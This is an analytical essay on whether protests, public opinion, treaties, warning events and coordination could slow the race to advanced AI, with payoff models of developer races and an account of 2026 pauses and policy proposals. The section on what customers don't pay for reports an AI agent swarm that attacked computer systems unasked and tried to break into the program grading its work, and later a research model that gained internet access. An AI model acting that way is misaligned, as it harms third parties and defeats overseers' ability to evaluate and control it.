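Ozden and Glover, in *Protest movements*, conclude that most protest movements achieve little, while a small share achieve a great deal. They were advising grantmakers, who can fund many movements and wait for the rare success. Any single campaign is likely to achieve much less than the famous examples suggest.

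### Numerical guesses about well-known protests

An essay on whether activists could restrain AI estimates how much protests changed the probability of each outcome in some of these cases. The essay was posted on an online forum after a summer research project.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's stricter climate targets, 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30 to 60 |
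| Europe's halt to approvals of GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| Reagan's shift toward the nuclear freeze | 20 to 40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10 to 30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10 to 30 |
| Early national bans on CFCs | 5 to 25 |
| Nuclear treaties after Reagan's shift | 5 to 15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear program | 1 to 15 |
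| Stricter ozone rules from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

The change in an outcome's probability is the right quantity to estimate, and it shows how bold some of the claims are. If protests raised the chance of Britain's climate targets by 70 percentage points, that chance was at most 30 percent without them.

The numbers are one person's guesses. The author spent two to five hours on each case, except GM crops, which took longer, and asked readers with more expertise to point out mistakes. The essay calls its ranges confidence intervals, but they don't come from a statistical sample. The author disclosed having taken part in AI protests.

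Some of the guesses have better support than others. SCoPEx was meant to study how reflective particles in the upper atmosphere might cool the Earth. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people, published a letter opposing a test flight in northern Sweden, and Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later. The timing makes their influence plausible. SPICE faced similar opposition, but its lead scientist blamed the cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent, so the essay attributes that cancellation less to protest.

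Other estimates depend on what one counts. Reagan changed how he talked about nuclear war but never adopted a freeze, so the estimate for his "shift" depends on whether a change in rhetoric counts as one. The range for the early CFC bans looks more reasonable if only organized environmental groups count as protesters, but too low if shoppers and campaigning scientists also count, since Europe had the same science but less public alarm and did much less to restrict CFCs.

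The table is useful as a summary of one informed reader's opinion. It cannot provide a success rate for protest, because the author looked for restrained technologies that had also attracted protests. It would also be a mistake to treat its figures as measurements in a forecast.

### Using rain to measure the effect of a crowd

To measure a protest's effect, researchers need to compare places that are alike except for the size of the protest, and such places are hard to find. Conservative towns, for example, hold bigger conservative rallies, but they would elect more conservatives even without them.

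Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to get around this problem. They studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that opposed higher taxes and government spending. On April 15, 2009, the income tax filing deadline, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies in 542 counties.

Madestam and colleagues first divided 2,758 counties by whether they got at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day, and 588 did. They compared rainy and dry counties that had similar chances of rain in April, and adjusted for region, population, income, race, unemployment and earlier votes. Rain reduced the share of residents who attended a rally by 0.082 percentage points, about half the average attendance. Since the weather doesn't depend on a county's politics, the two groups should otherwise have voted alike.

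They did not. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of residents who voted Republican was 1.04 points higher in the dry counties. Dividing the difference in votes by the difference in attendance gives the effect of one more protester:

1.04 / 0.082 ≈ 12.7 additional Republican votes

The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, at roughly 4 to 21 votes per protester. One protester could produce that many votes only by drawing in other people, and there is evidence that this happened. Dry counties had more local organizers and larger donations, and their Tea Party rallies the next year were about twice as large.

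The rallies also seem to have affected policy. In 2010, representatives from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union used to rate them. Democratic representatives from those districts were about 9 percentage points more likely to retire.

Madestam and colleagues then repeated the analysis with rain on 627 other April days from 1980 to 2008, which could not have affected the 2009 rallies. About 9 percent of those days produced an apparent effect on the Republican vote share at least as large, in either direction, as the estimate for the day of the rallies. When all the outcomes were combined, only about 3 percent of the days produced an effect that large. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the evidence on any single outcome is weaker.

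Gelman (2017), a statistician, points out in *When do protests affect policy?* that one storm can cover many neighboring counties, so the counties are not separate experiments. He thinks the real sample is closer to 5 or 10 than to 2,758. The test with other dates addresses much of this objection, since rain on those days also fell across whole regions. He distrusts the method but still thinks protests can matter by getting potential supporters more involved in politics.

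Another objection is that the calculation assumes rain affected votes only by reducing attendance. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, reviewed 289 studies, found 194 ways this assumption could fail when researchers use weather like this, and calculated that plausible side effects are often large enough to overturn published results. A single wet day a year and a half before an election has fewer side effects than a wet season, which can ruin harvests. But rain may have made the rallies less inspiring for those who came and discouraged reporters regardless of attendance. Local newspapers in rainy areas printed a fifth to a quarter fewer articles about the Tea Party that week. If rain had these effects, the rallies still mattered, but the figure of 12 or 13 votes per protester is too high.

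Scaling that figure up to the whole country is highly uncertain. Madestam and colleagues roughly estimate 3.2 to 5.8 million additional Republican votes. Republicans won the national House vote by about 5.8 million, so the upper estimate would attribute their entire lead to one day of rallies.

### What a larger set of protests shows

*Do protests work?* reviews five natural experiments on American protests, including the Tea Party study. In a natural experiment, chance partly determines which group each subject falls into, whereas in a laboratory a researcher would assign the groups. The review combines the Tea Party result with one from the 2017 Women's March and finds that if another 1 percent of the population protests, the vote share of the protesters' side rises by about 12 percentage points.

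Researchers may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. To allow for this, the review adds an imaginary study with no effect for each of the two real ones. The estimate then falls to about 6 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The review also leaves out a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, because rain at other times, which should not have mattered, appeared to affect the vote in six of nine tests. Violent protests in the 1960s seem to have reduced the Democratic vote among white people.

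The reviewer concludes that protests very probably work in some circumstances, and discloses a donation to PauseAI US, a group that organizes protests. All five experiments concern large, nationwide protests, so they provide little evidence about small ones.

Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, started from a database of nearly all American protests between 2017 and 2022, which reduces the problem of selecting famous cases. They identified 14 waves of protest on subjects including the environment, guns, immigration and race. They checked whether internet activity, opinion polls, voting and politicians' behavior changed after each wave began, and compared places with more protest to places with less.

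The protests led to many online searches and posts but had minimal effects on anything else. The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, which increased support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on racial issues. Gethin and Pons suggest that disruptive protests have more effect than orderly ones. That is hard to establish from one exception, since this wave was also unusually large and followed a killing that millions of people had watched on video. Protests generally did not turn the public against the protesters' cause unless they became violent.

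These results don't necessarily contradict those on the Tea Party. The 2009 rallies launched a movement, and many of the activists met there for the first time. A march for an established cause may add few new activists. A study of changes soon after a wave of protests begins could also miss slow effects, such as a new local group that influences an election years later. But Gethin and Pons's study is a better guide to the average large protest, because they did not choose a movement already known for its success.

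In an older study, *Useless Protest?*, Giugni followed the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements from the 1970s to 1995. He found that they had little if any effect on policy by themselves, and that any effect depended on having public opinion and political allies on their side. This fits the history of the nuclear freeze, whose supporters had the most influence when Congress could refuse to pay for missiles.

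### Does policy follow public opinion?

Protesters often try to change public opinion in the hope that policy will follow. In a 2014 article, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested how often US policy follows public opinion. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded the positions of powerful interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

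The opinions of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well when considered alone. But once Gilens and Page accounted for affluent people and interest groups, the estimated influence of middle-income people fell almost to zero. Mass-membership groups also had little independent influence. Even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time.

Bashir (2015) argues that this kind of analysis tends to underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens. Middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, so researchers have few disagreements from which to estimate each group's separate influence. Small errors in measuring opinion can then lead them to attribute one group's influence to the other.

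In 2017 the political scientists Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of affluent and middle-income people took opposite sides on only 185 of the questions. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of these and middle-income people on 47 percent, a gap of about 11 questions, which could easily be chance. This makes it hard to defend the claim that ordinary people have almost no influence, though it doesn't prove that politicians listened to middle-income people, since interest groups may have wanted the same outcome.

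Large majorities often fail to get a change they want, and this is the more relevant finding for dangers that threaten rich and poor alike. Public opinion is better able to stop a new policy than to start one. The surveys also record only what people say when asked. Opinions that lose politicians votes or companies customers are likely to have more influence, as when European supermarkets dropped GM ingredients.

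### How often treaties work

Even a government that gives in to public pressure may need other governments to act too, usually through a treaty. Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, led a ten-year study of how well treaties work. He writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records. More than 250,000 treaties exist, but the team found only 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects.

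Hoffman and colleagues (2022) combined the figures from the 82 better studies and concluded that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently succeeded. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman recommend stronger enforcement in other fields. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement showed potential to make treaties on subjects such as the environment and human rights more effective.

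Trade agreements may work better because members have a reason to enforce them. If a country breaks one by raising a tariff, it hurts exporters in another country, whose government can respond with a tariff of its own. A government that breaks a human rights treaty by torturing prisoners mostly harms its own people, so other members have less reason to punish it. Like trade agreements, the Montreal Protocol used trade to penalize countries, restricting trade with those that stayed out.

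The finding about enforcement may exaggerate how much penalties achieve, because governments are more willing to accept penalties in agreements they already expect to keep. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than countries would have done anyway. If so, good compliance is often the default outcome, and enforcement matters most when a treaty requires a real sacrifice.

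The 224 studies also do not cover a random sample of treaties, because researchers tend to study treaties for which they have data. Many of the studies compare members with non-members, which is impossible for a treaty that every country has joined. This comparison also understates a treaty's benefit if the treaty makes a practice so disreputable that non-members give it up too. That is a serious possibility, because Hoffman's team found that successful treaties worked more by changing norms than through long legal processes. The team's results are a good reason to doubt that a new treaty will work just because governments have signed it, but they do not show that most of the world's treaties are useless.

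### When a warning event leads to an agreement

A review of past crises finds that governments have responded very differently to warning shots, meaning frightening events that make a danger obvious. The review was written to judge whether such an event would lead governments to cooperate on AI, as some people expect.

| Event | Harm in other countries | International response |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Almost none | Voluntary safety reviews |
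| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Worldwide risk | Binding limits on CFCs in 1987 |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Fallout across Europe | Two binding conventions within five months |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Infections in many countries | Stronger rules on reporting outbreaks |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | Little | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19 pandemic, from 2020 | Worldwide | A pandemic treaty, adopted in 2025, without direct enforcement |

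The review concludes that an agreement is more likely under five conditions:

- An international body with technical expertise already exists.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political interests favor cooperation.
- Experts have a solution ready.

The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania frightened about 140,000 people into leaving their homes, but it released very little radiation. Other governments asked for the American reports and reviewed their own reactors. They saw no need for a treaty because the accident had exposed faults in American regulation.

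Chernobyl met all five conditions. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before the Soviet government admitted the accident, and its source was clear. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had both Soviet and Western members, employed nuclear and legal experts, and had already published voluntary guidelines that the new conventions could build on. Mikhail Gorbachev was also beginning to allow more openness.

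However, the two conventions required very little. Countries had to report accidents that could affect their neighbors and could request help more easily, but none had to close or rebuild a dangerous reactor. Governments might have taken much longer to agree on anything that expensive.

COVID-19 did far more harm than Chernobyl but led to a slower and weaker response, even though the World Health Organization already existed and the disease reached almost every country. Governments disagreed about how the pandemic had begun, the United States and China distrusted each other, and rich countries bought vaccines for their own people first. Negotiators took more than three years to agree on a treaty, which left the sharing of pathogen samples unsettled and did not include the United States.

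The five conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The review examines only four events in detail, which is too few to separate five overlapping conditions, and its author knew how each event had ended before listing the conditions. It also started with well-known crises, so it cannot show how often smaller warnings go unheeded. Fukushima shows how hard it is to isolate the cause of a response. It received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was again available, but no new treaty followed. The response may have been weaker because the accident did limited harm abroad, or because governments had already adopted the most obvious rules after Chernobyl.

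A warning can also have delayed effects that don't appear in a list of treaties. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and compare their safety records. It had no international role at first, but after Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world used it as the model for an association of their own.

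## AI developers and governments trying to slow a race

Like American nuclear companies after Three Mile Island, some leaders of AI companies responded to alarming incidents in the summer of 2026 by asking for outside inspectors, new laws and a slower pace. How much such joint measures matter depends on how safe AI would be if every company and government followed its existing incentives.

### Why AI might be safe by default

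Customers don't want software that invents facts, insults them or deletes their files. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to invest in alignment, the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Nielsen (2025) writes in *ASI existential risk* that this method was crucial to the launch of ChatGPT, because earlier chatbots had often been offensive and ChatGPT was far more polite. Developers have also had some success training models to refuse dangerous requests.

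Accidents can ruin a careless company. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving business two years later. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a woman along the street, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the next year. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, outlasted both. As with airlines, regulation added to market pressure, since the state of California took Cruise's cars off the road.

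The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organizations have to change how they work before they can rely on it, and they change most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. If so, regulators, insurers and courts will have time to learn from small failures. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control powerful systems with ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a program may access, even if alignment stays imperfect.

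Competition for staff may also help. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", which needs no agreement between companies. But he is describing his own company's success, and recruits can reward only the practices they can see.

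### What customers don't pay for

Customers notice at once when a chatbot is rude, so its developer has good reason to fix the problem. But in the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to break into the program grading their work. The incident involved OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) grants that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of the victims would not be customers of the company responsible.

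Nielsen argues that alignment work can add to the danger. The methods that make a chatbot acceptable to customers also make it profitable, and ChatGPT's success helped start a heavily funded race. He worries more about the power machines would give to whoever controls them than about machines escaping control. A superintelligent system, one that outperformed people at virtually every mental task, would speed up science, and some of its discoveries might be cheap ways to kill millions of people. A developer can train its own model to refuse to help with this, but armies and criminals can use models without such limits. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made one openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic viruses. Nielsen classes alignment as market-supplied safety, and preventing the spread of dangerous knowledge as non-market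 safety.

How much alignment research sped up the race depends on what companies would have done without it. They badly wanted a presentable chatbot, so they would probably have made one fairly soon anyway. If so, the researchers are less responsible for the race, but they also added less safety than they may think, since companies would have paid for much of the same work. Nielsen's argument is weakest if the machines themselves are the main danger, because alignment addresses that danger directly. He accepts that keeping control of AI may well be useful, but objects to treating it as the whole problem.

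Nielsen also accepts that people have dealt with most new technologies by fixing problems as they arose. That approach works only if institutions can keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He writes that AI could barely produce one working line of code four years earlier and now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

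Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that hospitals still change slowly however fast software improves. The best answer to this is in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group that expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, a process called recursive self-improvement. Slow adoption by hospitals would not hold back a system that was improving inside the company that built it. Amodei reported in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He and the forecasters may be wrong about how far this process will go, but its beginnings weaken the argument that institutions will have decades to adjust.

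Expert opinion gives some idea of the default risk. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about the next five years under business as usual for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities and a 16.6 percent chance from competition among developers and states. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. Business as usual also meant that nobody adopted further safeguards specific to AI, whereas companies following their own incentives would adopt some. When the experts assumed practical safeguards, they put the risk from competition at 10 percent or less.

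Companies had done little to prepare for the worst cases. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven of them on their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that none scored above a D. The institute had campaigned for a pause in AI development and probably graded strictly, but the companies themselves said they would build such systems within the decade.

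### A race between two developers

Even a developer that wants to be careful may rush if it fears that a rival will finish first. Suppose two developers, A and B, are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches the most capable people at every kind of mental work. The first to finish wins a prize worth 100. A developer that rushes beats one that takes care, and if both go at the same speed, each has an even chance. Assume for simplicity that careful development is completely safe, while a rushed system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize and inflicts a loss of D on each developer.

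If both take care, each can expect 50. If both rush, each can expect 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × D. A developer that rushes against a careful rival can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × D, and the rival can expect −0.1 × D. If D is 200, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 50, 50 | −20, 70 |
| A rushes | 70, −20 | 25, 25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both developers end up with 25 instead of 50. Now suppose that D is 1,000.

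| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 50, 50 | −100, −10 |
| A rushes | −10, −100 | −55, −55 |

If B takes care, A now prefers to take care too (50 against −10). If B rushes, A still prefers to rush (−55 against −100), although it expects a loss. The race becomes a coordination game once D passes 400. A worse disaster can therefore make cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

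Which table is closer to reality is a matter of judgment. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to establish when a situation has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. It also rates governing transformative AI as a harder coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons. The proofs cannot show that AI companies face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and the rating rests on scores that Dasdan assigned.

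### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

In both tables, A gains 45 by rushing if B rushes. The size of the disaster does not affect this gain, because when B rushes, the chance of disaster is 10 percent whatever A does. Tan (2026) builds a theory of AI races on this fact in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

In Tan's model, the developer that deploys AGI first (the leader) pays a cost I. The system is safe with probability π, in which case the leader gains its value, V. Otherwise a disaster costs both developers D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

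leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I, but deploying AGI has a positive expected payoff only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range where only the first condition holds the "suicide region", because developers in it deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so.

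Suppose that π is 0.8 and I is 10. A developer that expects its rival to deploy will try to deploy first whenever V is above 12.5. If D is 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 37.5, and if D is 1,000, only when V is above 262.5. Making a disaster ten times as harmful doesn't delay deployment, but it widens the suicide region from 25 to 250.

Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that holds back from a nuclear first strike normally avoids the war, so the horror of war is a reason to wait. An AI developer that holds back is still exposed to the danger if its rival deploys anyway.

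Developers have more reason to race when they think their own systems are safer than their rivals'. If a developer thinks its system has an 85 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 percent chance, going first seems to cut the risk of disaster by five percentage points. If the loss from disaster, D, is 1,000, that adds 50 to the value of winning. The more a developer fears disaster, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan names Amodei as an example. Amodei denies that his "race to the top" means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

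Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one developer waits, its rival will still deploy at the same time and with the same risk. Once that is uncertain, the disaster affects the developer's choice again. In the second table, A does better by taking care if it thinks B is at least 43 percent likely to do the same. If D were 10,000, a 5 percent chance would be enough. In Tan's own model, longer safety research also raises π, so both developers would be safer if both waited.

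The incentive to lead also depends on how the prize is divided. If the follower keeps a share S of the value V, leading beats following only when V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π). A 40 percent share raises that threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, and with an equal split nobody gains by going first. Tan therefore recommends sharing the winner's profits and making developers liable for unsafe deployment. Both remedies need a law or an agreement, so neither happens by default.

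### Is racing in anyone's interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They grant that AGI may be close and may let one country dominate the rest, but argue that a race would still increase several largely separate dangers. A rushed system might escape control, a malicious group might seize it, or a state about to lose might start a war to stop its rival. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, which would make winning less valuable than it looks.

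Their most important point is that each side influences the other. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race, while one that offers cooperation or credibly threatens a penalty may change the rival's mind. They concede that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible.

This is compatible with Tan's mathematics, but the papers disagree about whether the rival's choice is already fixed. The phrase "nobody's interest" is still too strong, because in the second table a developer that expects its rival to rush loses less by rushing too. But in that table both developers also have a strong reason to find out whether the other would hold back.

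### Slowing down in 2026

Dasdan's paper, dated November 26, 2026, states that "voluntary pauses fail to materialize." By then OpenAI had paused some of its work twice, and four days later Anthropic announced a delay.

Employees of AI companies had acted first. In July, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies had common safety standards.

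Amodei called for a slowdown later in September. He had previously argued that any substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. He now wanted one, he said, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the incident involving Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his call.

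OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. These incidents changed what company leaders said and led OpenAI to pause briefly, but they did not end the race. Tan predicts that warning shots will not deter developers from racing.

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

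On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

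Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news that it was delaying the training of its latest model over safety concerns (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The company had gone public only eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors will accept such delays, and they may have liked the prospect of rules that would also slow Anthropic's rivals.

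The delay may do little to postpone the danger. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what the delay and two related waiting periods would achieve. During a waiting period, a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90.

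| Measure | Median estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |

Postponing the run has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, and the later run can use what its researchers learn in the meantime. A waiting period slows the feedback from each AI model to the next, so its effect builds up. All these figures come from a model in which AI greatly accelerates its own development. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain, and thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

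Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He can be right about how far the pause sets Anthropic back even if Lifland is right about how much it benefits the world. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety work, which the estimate for the postponed run does not include.

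### Rules that would bind rivals too

Amodei's November essay proposes a law for the most advanced developers. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. A waiting period would apply to all of these companies, and the government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

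Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company will accept a larger sacrifice if its rivals have to make it too. Companies can't easily arrange this among themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

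David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than a company starting from nothing. Europe's rules on GM crops show that expensive approvals can leave a market to a few large firms. But the proposed law would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, and a waiting period for the most capable models would hardly affect small companies. A selfish motive also doesn't make a rule bad. Limits on CFCs protected the ozone layer even though DuPont stood to profit from them.

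Lifland supports the risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators but doubts that officials can tell when a model is safe enough to proceed. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is cruder, since it slows harmless research along with dangerous research, but nobody has to decide what counts as safe.

### The United States and China

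A law in one country does not bind developers in another. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He favors slowing it down, trying to coordinate with China on safety, and continuing to restrict exports of advanced technology to China.

In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his estimates, American companies could not take an extra year or two without losing their lead, unless China also slowed down or fell further behind.

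Lifland thinks that even two years would be too short, that making the risk very small will take many years, and that getting that much time probably requires an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then trying very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without falling behind. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group hopes to delay superintelligence until 2040.

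An American pause would be a first move that China could see and respond to, but it would use up part of the American lead. If China kept going at full speed, a three-month pause would leave a lead of three to nine months. The case for pausing therefore depends on how likely China is to respond in kind, and American essays are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would accept. Export restrictions protect the lead that allows the United States to pause without falling behind, but they may also persuade China that the United States only wants to win.

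During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would require little of either government, like the conventions on reporting nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl, and it would not slow AI development.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement to slow down needs something that inspectors can measure. Data centers are the easiest target, because large ones use enormous amounts of electricity and are hard to hide. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centers they build. It argues that recursive self-improvement will need a great deal of new capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it significantly. But the limit would leave existing data centers running, and better software lets the same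 machines do more.

It is harder to check what the computers are doing. From outside, a data center that serves customers looks much like one that runs AI research. Inspectors can watch workers destroy a missile, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy. Judging whether a company takes enough care, like judging the purpose of a biological laboratory, requires people on the inside.

Amodei calls placing evaluators inside AI companies the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. It is much easier to place an American evaluator in an American company than a foreign one in a Chinese or American laboratory, because each government would fear spying.

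Imperfect verification can be enough to deter cheating. In the first table, both developers get 50 if they agree to take care and keep to the agreement. A developer that secretly rushes gets 70 if nobody notices, but if inspectors expose it in time, the other developer rushes too and both get 25. Cheating therefore yields less than 50 on average when the chance of exposure is above 44 percent.

The chance of catching a cheater depends on how long the cheating takes. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of discovering a secret project each month, a six-month project has a 47 percent chance of exposure, and the agreement holds. If AI speeds up research and shortens the project to three months, the chance falls to 27 percent and cheating becomes worthwhile. Inspectors would then need about an 18 percent chance of discovery each month to keep the agreement in force.

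## Public pressure on AI policy

A law that made every American AI developer slow down would need to pass Congress and, in practice, get the president's signature. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In 2026 campaigners tried to turn that opinion into law, AI companies spent heavily on elections, and the federal government restricted some AI models for reasons that may have had little to do with public opinion.

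### The campaigners

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. Its protests are small. About 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 to complain that Google had released a model without the safety information it had promised. Two months later, 60 British politicians signed a PauseAI letter making the same complaint.

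ControlAI, a British group, mostly lobbies politicians in private. One of its staff briefed more than 70 of them between late 2024 and May 2025. The Guardian's *Scores of UK parliamentarians join call to regulate most powerful AI systems* (2025) reported that more than 100 members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures had backed the group's call for binding rules. It named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among the group's funders. Private briefings evidently persuade some politicians, but signing commits them to little, and it did not get the government to legislate. The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules before the 2024 election but ended 2025 without introducing a bill.

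In the United States, rallies followed the public warnings from AI company staff in September 2026. On September 18, a group marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response to the AI race. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) calls the group "small but vocal."

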